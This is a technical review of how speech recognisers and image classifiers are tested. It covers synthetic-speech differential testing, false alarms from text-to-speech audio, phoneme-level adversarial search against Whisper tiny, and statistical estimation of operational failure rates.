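A correct transcript from one reference recogniser does not prove that the audio is clear. If the text is "police officers" but the synthesiser produces something close to "police offices", a recogniser with a strong language model may still return "police officers" because that phrase is more common. The tool would then record a failure for a tested system that correctly transcribed the audio.

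### How the reference pool changes the count

In *CrossASR++*, Asyrofi, Yang and Lo (2021) tested the effect of adding a reference recogniser. They first ran an improved version of the tool with four recognisers, using each in turn as the system under test and the other three as references. They then added wav2vec 2.0 to the pool. Each run lasted five hours.

| System under test | Failures with three references | Failures with wav2vec 2.0 added | Reported increase |
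|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSpeech | 319 | 399 | 25.07% |
| DeepSpeech2 | 217 | 303 | 39.63% |
| wav2letter++ | 420 | 508 | 20.95% |
| Wit | 978 | 1,058 | 8.17% |

None of the four systems under test had changed. Each gained between 80 and 88 failures, although the percentages look very different. The rule explains why the gains are so similar. If the four original recognisers all get a sentence wrong and wav2vec 2.0 gets it right, an undecided case becomes a failure for all four. About 80 such sentences would account for most of the increase. The tool may have chosen different sentences in different runs, which could explain the small differences between the gains.

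The number of failures therefore depends on the whole pool as well as on the system under test. Testers can compare two recognisers fairly only if they use the same texts, synthesiser and pool. Even then, the rule is likely to favour the strongest recogniser, because the others often fail on the sentences it gets wrong, and those cases stay undecided. A tester of a leading commercial service should include references of similar quality, or have people listen to the undecided cases.

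The count also depends on how the tool picks its sentences. After each round, it trains a text classifier on the results so far and uses it to choose sentences likely to cause failures. With five recognisers, the tool found 1,574 failures without a classifier and 2,577 with the best one, an increase of 64%. Choosing sentences this way saves time but makes them less representative of ordinary use, so the share that fail is not an estimate of the failure rate in ordinary use.

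### Choosing and varying the texts

*ASDF* (Yuen, Pang and colleagues, 2023) extends the approach by making new sentences from those that have already caused failures. The tool can change the tense, make singular nouns plural, or add or delete words. It can also find a homophone of the word that caused the error and look up an example sentence that contains the homophone. If a recogniser got "brake" wrong, for instance, the next test might be a sentence with "break". The new sentences go through the same cross-check, which discards those that no recogniser transcribes correctly.

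These changes raised the number of texts that caused failures by 22.3% on average. The variety of failures probably grew by less than that, because each new sentence was made from one that had already failed. For example, a recogniser may fail on dozens of sentences because of a single problem, such as confusing "asked" with "ask".

ASDF also breaks the misrecognised words into phonemes and plots how often each phoneme occurs in them. This is more useful to a developer than a total, but the raw counts can mislead. Suppose "t" occurs 1,000 times in the texts, 50 of them in misrecognised words, while the middle sound of "measure" occurs 20 times, 10 of them in misrecognised words. The chart would rank "t" higher, although only 5% of its occurrences are in misrecognised words, compared with 50% for the rarer sound. Dividing each phoneme's count by its total occurrences in the texts would solve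 this.

#### Predicting errors from the text

CrossASR's predictor treats a sentence with one wrong word in the same way as a sentence with ten. Yang, Shi and colleagues (2023), in *Prioritizing Speech Test Cases*, instead estimate the chance of an error for each word. Their tool, PROPHET, uses a language model that they fine-tuned on a small number of the recogniser's past transcripts. It splits the text into n words or pieces of words and computes

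score(text) = (1/n) · Σᵢ P(piece i is wrong)

Suppose a text has 5 pieces, one with an error probability of 0.9 and four with 0.05. Its score is 1.1 / 5 = 0.22. A text of 20 pieces with two at 0.9 and the rest at 0.05 scores 2.7 / 20 = 0.135, so it ranks lower even though it will probably produce more errors. Ranking by the average makes sense when the tester's budget is a fixed number of minutes of audio.

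Yang and colleagues compared six ways of choosing texts for three recognisers on 12 collections of accented English. PROPHET found the most errors in 35 of the 36 combinations of recogniser and collection. For the same amount of audio, its texts produced a word error rate 12.63% higher on average than those chosen by CrossASR's predictor, which came second. A method that chose texts with a rich mix of phonemes did significantly worse than the others. A tester can count phonemes to see which sounds are missing from a test set, but this seems to be a poor way to find errors quickly.

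This experiment used human recordings rather than synthesised speech. PROPHET is also useful for synthetic speech, but it may be most useful for choosing which sentences to pay people to read. Its advantage was less clear for retraining, where its texts gave the largest improvement in only 11 of the 36 combinations, compared with 7 for CrossASR's predictor.

#### Speech that few collections contain

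A synthesiser can also produce kinds of speech scarce in existing collections. *ASTER* (2023) presents a method that generates stuttered speech to test whether recognisers work for people who stutter. Its developers tried it on open and commercial systems and sorted 1,069 recognition errors by hand.

When the generator adds stutters or repeated words to the text, the tester has to decide which transcript counts as correct before counting errors. If "turn on the light" becomes "t-t-turn on the the light", a voice assistant needs the intended transcript, while a speech therapist may want the verbatim one.

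### Retraining on synthetic failures

In *Can Differential Testing Improve Automatic Speech Recognition Systems?*, Asyrofi, Yang and colleagues retrained DeepSpeech on the generated tests, in a project called ASREvolve. After each one-hour round of testing, they fine-tuned the recogniser on the passes and failures found so far. They held out the failures from the first round as a test set.

Over five rounds, the tool found 399 failures in the original recogniser and 296 in the one that the researchers retrained between rounds, a fall of 25.81%. On the test set, the word error rate fell from 7.99% to 4.33%. This shows that the recogniser learned from the tests, but it may have learned mainly about one synthetic voice. The same synthesiser produced the audio for both the training and the test sentences, which all came from parliamentary proceedings. The test set also contained only sentences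 that the original DeepSpeech had got wrong, so there was more room for improvement than for new errors. The researchers did not test the retrained recogniser on recordings of people, which would show whether retraining had helped users.

They also put the retrained DeepSpeech into the reference pool for the other four recognisers and repeated the tests on the same sentences. They found 17, 20, 20 and 17 more failures in the four recognisers, increases of between 1.52% and 7.25%, again without changing the recognisers themselves.

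### Failures that disappear when a person reads the text

Lau, Tan and colleagues (2023), in *Synthesizing Speech Test Cases with Text-to-Speech?*, asked how often a recogniser fails on synthetic speech but succeeds when a person reads the same text. They call such a case a false alarm. They used 9,925 recordings from LJ Speech, a collection of one woman reading from books, and 12,000 from LibriSpeech. Four synthesisers generated speech from the text of each recording, and five recognisers transcribed the original and the four synthetic versions.

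A case counted as a false alarm if it met three conditions:

- the recogniser under test transcribed the human recording correctly;
- the same recogniser got the synthetic version wrong;
- at least one other recogniser also got the synthetic version wrong.

The last condition is meant to separate a fault in the audio from a weakness of a single recogniser.

The average word error rate was about 10% on the human recordings and 27% on the synthetic ones. The tables give false alarms as a share of all synthetic tests, calculated from the researchers' counts.

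| Synthesiser | LJ Speech | LibriSpeech | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | 9.3% | 22.9% | 16.7% |
| GlowTTS | 17.1% | 29.5% | 23.9% |
| Festival | 22.5% | 33.4% | 28.4% |
| Espeak | 26.8% | 35.4% | 31.5% |

| Recogniser | LJ Speech | LibriSpeech | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSpeech | 11.0% | 28.8% | 20.8% |
| DeepSpeech2 | 21.0% | 41.6% | 32.3% |
| Vosk | 21.0% | 5.8% | 12.7% |
| wav2letter++ | 18.6% | 31.8% | 25.8% |
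| wav2vec 2.0 | 22.9% | 43.4% | 34.2% |

The paper's introduction describes the overall percentages for recognisers as shares of failed tests, but they match the counts only as shares of all tests. False alarms therefore make up a larger share of failures than the introduction states. For example, if half of all synthetic recordings cause an error and 17% of all recordings are false alarms, about a third of the errors are false alarms. Lau and colleagues report that developers expect a testing tool to produce fewer than 10% false alarms. Only Google's synthesiser on LJ Speech meets that limit, and it would probably exceed it if false alarms were measured as a share of reported failures.

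The number of false alarms depends on the synthesiser. Five of the researchers rated ten samples from each synthesiser on a scale from 1 to 5, and gave Google and GlowTTS 4.6, Festival 2.2 and Espeak 1.6. Google and GlowTTS also produced the fewest false alarms, but GlowTTS produced noticeably more than Google, so a voice that sounds good to people can still be harder for recognisers to transcribe.

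#### Reading the figures for recognisers

A recogniser can have a low share of false alarms because it transcribes human recordings badly, since a false alarm requires a correct transcript of the human version. Vosk did so badly on the human recordings in LibriSpeech that Lau and colleagues leave its 5.8% share of false alarms out of their analysis. The same reasoning weakens their view that DeepSpeech is the best recogniser by this measure. It may have fewer false alarms than wav2vec 2.0, which has the most, partly because it gets fewer human recordings completely right.

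The higher shares on LibriSpeech also have explanations largely unrelated to the synthesisers. Several of the recognisers were trained on LibriSpeech, possibly including some of the same human recordings. The 12,000 LibriSpeech recordings are also longer, averaging about 15 seconds (50 hours in total), while those in LJ Speech average under 7 seconds. A single wrong word makes a whole transcript count as wrong. If a recogniser gets 2% of synthetic words wrong, independently of one another, it will make at least one mistake in 29% of 17-word sentences and 51% of 35-word sentences.

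These figures cannot be applied directly to CrossASR's reports either. The researchers' rule, as they describe it, includes cases in which all five recognisers got the synthetic speech wrong. CrossASR would label those cases undecided and not report them. In the remaining false alarms, one or more references got the synthetic speech right and at least one other got it wrong. The number of these would be more useful to CrossASR users, but the published totals do not separate them.

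#### What went wrong in the audio

The researchers listened to 500 false alarms. Many came from sounds that the synthesiser pronounced weakly, so recognisers returned "offices" for "officers", "ask" for "asked" or "is" for "as". Others involved homophones, such as "toll" and "tole", or names with more than one pronunciation, such as "Marley". The sample came from the words that recognisers most often got wrong, so it shows common causes but not their overall frequency.

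Some of these may be real failures for other speakers. Many people in England do not pronounce the "r" in "officers", so the word sounds much like "offices". A recogniser that fails on the synthetic version could also fail on their speech, even if it correctly transcribes the person in the dataset. A correct transcription of one human recording therefore casts doubt on a reported failure but does not rule it out. Before discarding a report, the tester should have several people with different accents read the sentence.

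#### Estimating false alarms from text

Lau and colleagues also trained a recurrent network to predict which texts would cause false alarms. Each text had produced 20 test cases, one for every pair of synthesiser and recogniser. They labelled a text as a problem if more than 10 of its test cases were false alarms, and 4,769 of the 21,925 texts met that threshold. They trained the network on 60% of the texts, validated it on 10% and tested it on the remaining 30%.

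The network found 96.4% of the problem texts in the test set, and 98.3% of the texts it flagged were problems. Its accuracy was 98.5%, compared with 78.2% for a program that never flags anything. These results are surprisingly good for a network that receives only text, since the fault usually lies in how a particular synthesiser reads the text. Text length may have been a useful clue, because longer texts offer more chances for error.

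The test texts came from the same two collections as the training texts, and both used the same synthesisers and recognisers. Lau and colleagues say that the estimator may perform differently on other data. It would also need retraining after a change of synthesiser, because a word that Espeak garbles may be clear in a newer voice. The estimator flags whole texts, so a tester who drops every flagged text also loses any real failures those texts contain. It would be safer to use the estimator to decide which texts people should read aloud first.

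### Altering single sounds inside a synthesiser

CrossASR and its successors change the text and leave the synthesiser alone. Wilbrand Peña and colleagues keep the text and change how the synthesiser pronounces it. Their tool, GATAS, uses StyleTTS2, a neural synthesiser that represents each phoneme as a list of 512 numbers before turning the lists into sound. For each phoneme i, the tool draws a random list zᵢ with the same average and spread as the original lists. It then mixes zᵢ with the original list hᵢ:

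h′ᵢ = (1 − κᵢ) · hᵢ + κᵢ · zᵢ

The weight κᵢ lies between 0 and 1. An original number of 0.8, a random number of −0.2 and a weight of 0.3 give 0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × (−0.2) = 0.5. A weight of 0 leaves the phoneme unchanged, so weights of 0.3, 0 and 0 for the three phonemes in "light" would change only the "l". The speaker's voice, timing and rhythm stay the same.

For a sentence with 25 phonemes, the tool searches over 25 weights instead of 12,800 separate numbers, which makes the search much easier. The decoder at the end of the synthesiser also tends to turn any mixture into something that sounds like speech.

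#### Two objectives

GATAS searches for audio that changes the transcript a lot while sounding almost the same. To measure the transcript, it removes function words such as "the" and "on", reduces the remaining words to their basic forms and computes

F₁ = (content words of the text that appear in the transcript) / (content words of the text)

In one test, "A pound of sugar costs more than eggs" became "A town of Shubber costs more than eggs". Two of the four content words ("pound", "sugar", "cost" and "egg") remain, so F₁ is 0.5. F₁ is a poor guide to some dangerous errors, because standard lists of function words usually include "not". Replacing "not" with another function word would leave F₁ at 1, even if it reversed the sentence's meaning.

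For sound quality, GATAS uses PESQ, an automatic comparison between altered and original speech that gives a score from −0.5 to 4.5. The tool rescales the score to run from 0 to 1 and inverts it:

F₂ = 1 − (PESQ + 0.5) / 5

Lower values are better for both objectives. The search stops early when F₁ is at most 0.5 and, according to the paper's text, the raw PESQ score is about 3.5 or more. This PESQ limit corresponds to a rescaled score of at least 0.8, or an F₂ of at most 0.2. The paper misprints the condition as a rescaled score of at most 0.2, applying the limit for the inverted score, F₂, to the rescaled score itself. As printed, the condition would require a raw score of 0.5 or less and so accept only very poor audio.

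#### The search

The tool looks for good weights with an evolutionary algorithm:

```
draw the random list for each phoneme
create 100 sets of weights, with one weight per phoneme
repeat for up to 100 generations:
    for each set of weights:
        mix the lists and synthesise the audio
        get the recogniser's transcript
        compute F1 and F2
    update the archive of best compromises
    stop if a set in the archive meets both limits
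    create new sets by combining and mutating good ones
return the audio for the best compromise in the archive
```

The archive keeps a set of weights unless another set is at least as good on both objectives and better on one. Suppose three sets have F₁ and F₂ values of (0.5, 0.2), (0.3, 0.4) and (0.6, 0.3), where lower is better. The archive keeps (0.5, 0.2), which produces better-sounding audio, and (0.3, 0.4), which produces audio that changes more words in the transcript. It drops (0.6, 0.3) because (0.5, 0.2) is better on both objectives. Keeping several compromises stops the search from settling too early on loud distortion or on changes too slight to affect the transcript.

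#### Results and baselines

Wilbrand Peña and colleagues tested GATAS on Whisper tiny, the smallest version of Whisper, using 100 of the Harvard Sentences, short English sentences written to test how well people understand speech. They compared it with three other methods. Waveform uses the same search and objectives as GATAS but mixes the finished waveform with random noise. SMACK combines an evolutionary search with estimated gradients to alter features such as rhythm and intonation. PGD is a white-box method that follows the recogniser's gradients.

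Ten people rated ten recordings from each method, and ten of unaltered synthetic speech, on a scale from 1 to 5. "Coherence" in the table is their rating of whether the spoken content made sense.

| Method | Success rate | Technical quality | Coherence | Average queries | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered synthetic speech | – | 4.92 | 4.01 | – | – |
| GATAS | 98% | 4.81 | 3.86 | 5,067 | 222 s |
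| Waveform | 99% | 1.24 | 1.33 | 7,039 | 362 s |
| SMACK | 100% | 1.31 | 1.57 | 300 | 224 s |
| PGD | 100% | 3.73 | 3.98 | 200 | 16 s |

The comparison with Waveform is the most informative because the two methods differ only in what they mix. It is strong evidence that altering phonemes inside a synthesiser preserves sound quality much better than adding random noise to the waveform. The experiment did not include changes such as echo or frequency masking, so it doesn't show that GATAS is better than those.

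SMACK was at a disadvantage because its developers designed it to produce a chosen transcript on older recognisers, and Wilbrand Peña and colleagues had to replace its objective for this test. PGD needed far fewer queries than GATAS and scored slightly higher for coherence, but a customer of a commercial service cannot use it.

GATAS is expensive to run on a service that charges per query. At 5,067 queries per sentence, the 100 sentences took about 507,000 transcriptions, or roughly 420 hours of audio if each recording lasts three seconds. A tester could run the search on a local recogniser and try the finished recordings on the paid service, but Wilbrand Peña and colleagues did not test whether recordings that cause errors in one recogniser also cause them in another.

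#### What counts as a success

The 98% counts every search that changed the transcript at all, including those that used all their queries without meeting both limits. The average character-level difference between the transcripts was 0.047 for GATAS. If that is the share of characters that changed, it amounts to about two letters in a 40-character sentence. Two changed letters can spoil two words, since one letter is enough to turn "light" into "night", or they can be a trivial difference in spelling. The researchers' examples involve much larger changes, so they may not be typical.

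Wilbrand Peña and colleagues treat a small difference as an advantage because it shows that the transcript did not become nonsense. A tester looking for serious failures would learn more from the share of results that met both limits than from the success rate. It would also help to know how often Whisper tiny got the unaltered synthetic speech wrong, since the search would not have caused those errors.

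The researchers acknowledge that one small recogniser and a synthesiser with a single voice may not represent others. Whisper tiny is probably easier to mislead than larger versions. The Harvard Sentences are also harder to recognise than everyday speech, because their words are difficult to predict from context, so a recogniser can't easily work out a damaged one. However, Whisper ran in a mode designed to give the same transcript for the same audio each time, so random variation is unlikely to explain many of the changes.

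#### Whether the words are still the same

The biggest doubt is whether people still hear the original sentence. GATAS alters the phonemes themselves, so it could turn the "l" of "light" into a clear "n". "Night" would then be the correct transcription, and the failure reported for Whisper would be a false positive. The image generator Sinvad had the same problem with house numbers.

The ratings cannot rule this out. A clearly spoken "turn on the night" would deserve full marks for technical quality. It might lose a little for coherence, but even the unaltered sentences averaged only 4.01 on that scale. PESQ does not help much either, because one altered consonant takes up only a small part of a recording. The raters did not write down what they heard, so there is no direct check on whether the words had changed.

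Three other recognisers could first check the 100 finished recordings, which would take only 300 queries. If at least one returns the original sentence, the words are probably still audible, by the same reasoning as in CrossASR. If all three return "night", people should listen to the recording before counting it as a failure.

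## From failures found to the failure rate in use

GATAS changed Whisper tiny's transcript for 98 of 100 sentences, but that figure doesn't measure how often Whisper tiny gets ordinary speech wrong. Test generation produces several numbers that are easy to confuse. Suppose a tester starts with 100 recordings that a recogniser transcribes correctly. A generator makes 45,000 altered versions and finds at least one failing version for 90 of the recordings. It saves 2,700 failing versions, which the tester traces to four causes. Meanwhile, customers get a wrong transcript for 1.95% of their recordings.

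| Number | In the example | What it depends on besides the system under test |
|---|---|---|
| Success rate of the generator | 90% of searches, or 6% of generated versions | The choice of seeds, the limit on changes and the length of the search |
| Count of failing inputs | 2,700 | How long the generator runs and how many near-copies it keeps |
| Count of distinct faults | 4 | How the tester groups the failing inputs |
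| Failure rate | 1.95% | What users send to the system |

Customers can learn what to expect only from the failure rate. Coverage cannot replace it, since Chen and colleagues found that the correlation between coverage and failures can be positive for one model and negative for another.

### An average over what users send

The operational profile is the probability distribution of the inputs that a system meets in use. For a voice assistant, short requests in a kitchen have a high probability and a poem shouted over a chainsaw has a very low one. Let P(x) be the probability that the next input is x, and let F(x) be 1 if the system fails on x and 0 if it does not. The failure rate is the expected value of F over the profile:

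λ = E[F(X)] = Σₓ P(x) · F(x)

*Assessing the Reliability of Deep Learning Classifiers Through Robustness Evaluation* (Zhao, Huang and colleagues, 2021) defines the failure rate of an image classifier in this way. It uses an integral instead of a sum because it treats pixel values as continuous.

The tester also has to define what counts as one input. At a failure rate of 1.95% per sentence, a 50-sentence dictation has about a 63% chance of containing at least one failure, if failures are independent.

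Suppose 95% of a recogniser's use is clean speech, on which it fails 1% of the time, and 5% is noisy speech, on which it fails 20% of the time. The failure rate is

0.95 × 1% + 0.05 × 20% = 0.95% + 1.00% = 1.95%

A tester who wants to learn about noise might take 1,000 clean and 1,000 noisy recordings. On average, 10 clean and 200 noisy ones will fail. The raw failure rate is 210 out of 2,000, or 10.5%. This is more than five times the true rate in use, because noisy speech makes up half of the test set but only a twentieth of the speech in use.

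The tester can correct this by weighting each result. If Q(x) is the probability with which the tester picks input x, the estimate from n tests is

estimate of λ = (1/n) · Σᵢ F(xᵢ) · P(xᵢ) / Q(xᵢ)

Clean recordings get a weight of 0.95 / 0.5 = 1.9 and noisy ones a weight of 0.05 / 0.5 = 0.1. The weighted failures add up to 10 × 1.9 + 200 × 0.1 = 39, so the weighted failure rate is 39 / 2,000 = 1.95%.

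In this example, the weighted sample estimates the failure rate about as precisely as 2,000 recordings picked at random from use. The standard error, which measures how far an estimate typically lies from the true value, is about 0.31 percentage points for both. But the random recordings would contain only about 39 failures, compared with 210 in the weighted sample. A tester can therefore deliberately collect difficult inputs and still estimate the failure rate, provided the weights are right.

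### Where weighting stops working

To set the weights, testers need the operational profile, which they often do not know. Zhao and colleagues point out that developers tend to balance training data so that the model does well on every class, so the proportions in that data are a poor guide to those in use. If noisy speech is 15% of use instead of the assumed 5%, the failure rate is 3.85%, and the tester has underestimated it by half. Estimating the proportions is easier than measuring failures, because it takes only unlabelled recordings from use and a way to sort them into clean and noisy. But the proportions can change after release, for example when a company starts selling its assistant for cars.

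A test set may also lack a kind of input that occurs in use. If 3% of requests come from children and the tester has no recordings of children, reweighting the test results cannot account for those requests. Assuming the other 97% fail at a rate of 1.95%, the overall failure rate could be anywhere from 1.9%, if the recogniser never fails on children, to 4.9%, if it always does.

Generated tests often have the opposite problem. A camera is extremely unlikely to produce a picture in which a search has chosen the change to every pixel, so the picture's weight is close to zero however badly the classifier fails on it. If the whole test set consists of such pictures, reweighting can't give a useful estimate of the failure rate in use. In *Detecting Operational Adversarial Examples for Reliable Deep Learning*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2021) argue that such tests can waste effort on failures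 that users will rarely meet. They propose looking for "operational" adversarial examples, which are relatively likely to occur in use.

Even when the groups are in the right proportions, the tests within each group must resemble the inputs met in use. Suppose the tester replaces the 1,000 noisy recordings with 1,000 that a generator has optimised to cause errors, and 90% of them fail. Giving noisy speech its proper weight of 5% still produces an inflated estimate of 0.95% + 4.5% = 5.45%. A generator's success rate has this problem because the generator keeps searching until it finds an input that causes an error. The choice of seeds distorts the rate further. TAEFuzz, for example, started only from pictures that nearly all the networks labelled correctly, which excludes most of the failures that occur without any alteration.

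### When no test fails

A tester may draw n inputs from the operational profile and find no failures. The failure rate could still be above zero. If it is λ, the chance that n independent tests all pass is (1 − λ)ⁿ. Setting this chance to 5% and solving for λ gives an upper bound with 95% confidence:

λ ≤ 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

After 300 tests without a failure, the tester can claim a failure rate below about 1%. Claiming a rate below 0.1% takes about 3,000 such tests. The simple formula behind these figures no longer applies if any test fails.

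The bound holds only for inputs drawn independently from the profile. Three hundred altered versions of one recording mostly repeat the same test, so they do not support a 1% bound. Three hundred unsuccessful attempts by a generator to cause a failure do not support it either, although they are some evidence of how hard failures are to find near the generator's seeds.

Small random samples often contain no failures even when the system has some. In *Operation is the hardest teacher*, Guerriero, Pietrantuono and Russo (2021) repeatedly sampled test images for a digit classifier that fails on 0.95% of them. They report that 18 of 30 random samples of 50 images contained no failures, giving an estimated accuracy of 100%. This is about the expected number, since a sample of that size has a 62% chance of containing no failures. Reporting the bound of 3/50, or 6%, for these samples would have been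 more honest than reporting "no errors".

### DeepEST

Random sampling also uses most of its labels on inputs that the system handles correctly. Guerriero and colleagues designed DeepEST to find more failures with the same number of labels while still estimating accuracy. From a large collection of unlabelled images from use, DeepEST selects the ones that people will be paid to label, say 200, using a rough indicator of where failures are likely. The indicator can be the classifier's confidence (the probability it gives to its chosen label), likelihood surprise or distance surprise (which both compare the image with the training data), or a combination of confidence and distance surprise.

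The method picks the first image at random. For each later pick, it follows the hint with a probability of 80% and otherwise chooses at random from the remaining images. When the hint is confidence, it considers images with a confidence below 0.7 and favours those with the lowest confidence. The random picks stop the search from staying in one group of suspicious images. They also give every image some chance of being selected, which the weighting requires.

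After each label, the method makes a new estimate. Let N be the number of images in the collection, s the number of failures found before this step, y the new result (1 for a failure and 0 for a pass) and q the probability with which the method picked the new image. The estimate for this step is

z = (s + y/q) / N

Suppose the collection has 10,000 images, the tester has already found 20 failures, and the next image, picked with a probability of 1/500, also fails. The failure rate estimate for this step is (20 + 500) / 10,000 = 5.2%. If the image passes, the estimate is 0.2%. The estimates from single steps therefore vary widely, and DeepEST averages all of them.

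Guerriero and colleagues tested five combinations of classifier and image collection. Each had 10,000 test images with known labels, so they could compare each estimate with the true accuracy. Each method got 200 labels and ran 30 times. The table shows the average number of failures found and the precision, which is one divided by the mean squared error (the average squared difference between the estimate and the true accuracy). Precision is given relative to random sampling, so a value above 1 means the method was more precise.

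| Classifier and images | True failure rate | Random: failures | DeepEST with confidence: failures | Relative precision | DeepEST with combined hint: failures | Relative precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CN5, MNIST | 0.95% | 1.9 | 44.6 | 0.81 | 11.9 | 7.86 |
| LeNet5, MNIST | 1.32% | 2.8 | 65.1 | 0.63 | 24.1 | 16.81 |
| CN12, CIFAR-10 | 19.34% | 37.9 | 106.1 | 0.63 | 70.8 | 2.81 |
| VGG16, CIFAR-10 | 6.41% | 12.6 | 85.0 | 0.14 | 24.9 | 0.51 |
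| VGG16, CIFAR-100 | 29.52% | 57.3 | 131.2 | 0.30 | 108.7 | 0.69 |

Selecting inputs by confidence found the most failures in every case, but its estimates were always less precise than those from random sampling. The error of random sampling shrinks predictably as the sample grows, so the ratio of another method's error to it can be converted into an equivalent number of random labels. For VGG16 on CIFAR-10, 200 labels chosen using confidence estimated accuracy about as precisely as 28 random ones. The combined hint did better than random sampling in three of the five cases. The ratios are rough because each method was run only 30 times.

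The abstract's claim of 5 to 30 times as many failures holds mainly for the two classifiers of digits, which rarely fail. On CN12, confidence found 2.8 times as many failures as random sampling, and likelihood surprise found about as many as random sampling (38.1 against 37.9).

A tester who cannot see inside the model cannot use the surprise measures or the combined hint. A tester who receives output scores can still use confidence, which mainly helps to find failures. A tester who receives only labels or transcripts cannot use confidence either, and needs a hint from the inputs, such as measured noise or the length of a recording.

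### DeepSample

Three years later, the same researchers published *DeepSample* (Guerriero, Pietrantuono and Russo, 2024), which compared DeepEST with seven other ways of choosing images. They used nine classifiers and two networks that predict steering angles. To get realistic accuracies, they trained the classifiers from scratch and set aside 60,500 MNIST digits, 33,500 CIFAR-10 pictures and 15,000 CIFAR-100 pictures to represent the inputs the classifiers would receive in use. They tried budgets of 50, 100, 200, 400 and 800 labels and repeated each test 30 times.

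One of their methods, stratified sampling, works much like the example with clean and noisy speech. It sorts the images into ten groups with similar values of the hint, labels a few from each group and combines the results according to the size of the groups:

estimate of λ = Σₚ (Nₚ / N) · λₚ

Nₚ is the number of images in group p, and λₚ is the share of the group's labelled images that failed. A group gets more labels if it is larger or if the hint varies more within it.

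Another method, unequal probability sampling, picks each image with a probability proportional to the hint and divides each failure by that probability. The table shows the average number of failures among 200 labels when confidence was the hint.

| Method | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random sampling | 14.6 | 57.3 | 78.0 |
| Stratified sampling | 38.4 | 78.7 | 109.2 |
| Unequal probability sampling | 69.8 | 106.9 | 143.6 |
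| DeepEST | 80.5 | 108.7 | 136.4 |

In the 2024 comparison, DeepEST's accuracy estimates were significantly worse than those of most other methods. DeepEST was tested with confidence and each of the two surprise measures separately, but not with the combined hint, which had given the best estimates in 2021. The results therefore show that DeepEST estimates accuracy poorly with a single hint, but not how the combined version would have ranked.

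Stratified sampling was the safest choice for estimating accuracy, ranking among the three best methods in 22 of 24 comparisons across tasks, budgets, datasets and hints. Unequal probability sampling best balanced finding failures with estimating accuracy. Random sampling did better than its simplicity suggests, and was the only method whose error was smallest at the largest budget for all 11 networks.

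Methods that rely on a hint can go badly wrong when the hint is misleading. Suppose there are 10,000 images and a budget of 200 labels, and the classifier is so confident about one picture that the method picks it with a probability of only one in a million. If that picture turns up and fails, it alone adds

1 / (200 × 10,000 × 0.000001) = 0.5

to the estimated failure rate, or 50 percentage points. The estimate is still correct on average over a great many repetitions, but a tester who runs the method once may get an absurd number. Guerriero and colleagues saw spikes of this sort mainly in a two-stage method, which first picks a group according to the hint and then an image at random within it.

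The estimation errors for the classifiers appear mostly in charts, but the formula for random sampling gives an idea of their size. For a classifier with 90.3% accuracy, the standard error is about 2.1 percentage points with 200 labels and 1.0 with 800, so four times as many labels halve the error. On one steering network, the researchers report a typical error of 0.4% for stratified sampling and 3.2% for DeepEST, both using likelihood surprise. They measure labelling effort by the number of labels rather than in money. If a label takes one minute, 200 labels take a little over three hours and the 60,500 digits would take about 1,000 hours.

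### Combining local robustness with the operational profile

Zhao and colleagues try to get more information from labelled images by testing many slightly altered copies. They divide the space of possible inputs into cells so small that every input in a cell should have the same correct label. They then estimate how likely an input from use is to fall in each cell, and what share of random inputs in the cell the classifier gets wrong. The failure rate is the weighted sum

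λ = Σᵢ Opᵢ · λᵢ

where Opᵢ is the probability of cell i in use and λᵢ is the failure rate inside it. With three cells that have probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 and failure rates of 0.1%, 1% and 20%, the result is 0.07% + 0.2% + 2% = 2.27%.

Most cells contain no labelled data, so Zhao and colleagues guess each one's correct label by taking the label that the classifier most often gives to random inputs in the cell. If the classifier is wrong throughout such a cell, the method treats the wrong label as correct and records no failures there. They acknowledge that relying on the classifier's own labels is a strong assumption for models that perform very badly in some regions. They are more cautious with cells that contain data with different labels, and count every input in them as a failure.

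The method was tried on three sets of points in a square, where every cell could be examined, and on two image collections. The unweighted average in the table treats inputs in use as equally likely to fall in any of the examined cells.

| Data | Error on test set | Unweighted average over cells | Estimated failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Points, main example | 1.80% | 0.30% | 0.49% |
| Points, sparse data | 8.00% | 0.80% | 0.83% |
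| Points, dense data | 0.79% | 0.47% | 0.52% |
| MNIST | 2.35% | 10.66% | 3.65% |
| CIFAR-10 | 8.53% | 23.81% | 23.44% |

The estimate for sparse data is hard to accept. It is only about a tenth of the 8.00% error on the test points, which is an unbiased estimate of the failure rate if those points represent use. Zhao and colleagues attribute the gap to the model's robustness to small changes. Another likely cause is that sparse data leave many cells empty, and the labels for those cells come from the classifier's own predictions.

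The published confidence bounds also look far too narrow. For the sparse data, the upper bound is 0.832%, barely above the estimate of 0.829%. The formula adds 1.96 times the standard deviation (the square root of the variance), but the printed bounds match 1.96 times the printed variance. Either the table labels standard deviations as variances, or the bounds are wrong. If the printed variance is right, the upper bound should be about 1.56%, which is still far below the error on the test set.

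Images have far too many cells to examine them all. The researchers compressed the pictures, ranked the compressed cells by their estimated probability in use and tested the top 170,000 for MNIST and 23,000 for CIFAR-10. At the reported times per cell, this takes about 20 hours of computing for MNIST and 43 for CIFAR-10, without further human labels. They report no confidence bounds for these two results. The estimate of 23.44% for CIFAR-10 also assumes that all small changes to the pixels within a cell are equally likely, which isn't true of images from real cameras.

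A longer account, *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance* (2021), replaces the top cells with a random sample of the small regions around known images and weights each region by its estimated probability in use. The method assumes that the known images already occur in the same proportions as in use, so the weighting appears to count common images twice. In the speech example, a sample with 95% clean and 5% noisy recordings already gives an estimate of 1.95%, and weighting it again by 0.95 and 0.05 lowers the estimate to about 1.05%. A simple average would be correct here, because weights are needed only when the sample's proportions differ from those in use.

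Testing around known inputs is a sound idea, but these results do not justify using the method in place of a labelled sample of inputs from actual use. It is more useful as a supplement that shows how sensitive the classifier is near common inputs.

### Failures on unaltered recordings and pictures

Testing on unaltered recordings avoids the question of how realistic the alterations are. Koenecke, Choi and colleagues (2024), in *Careless Whisper*, gave Whisper recordings of people with and without aphasia, a disorder that affects language. In tests run in 2023, about 1% of the transcripts contained whole phrases or sentences that nobody had spoken. The researchers judged 38% of these passages harmful, for example because they added violence or a false claim of authority. Recordings with longer stretches without speech were more likely to produce them. The figures describe an old version of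 Whisper and a particular group of speakers, so they are now mainly of historical interest, but they show why sample size matters. At a rate of 1%, a tester needs about 300 recordings for a 95% chance of seeing even one such transcript.

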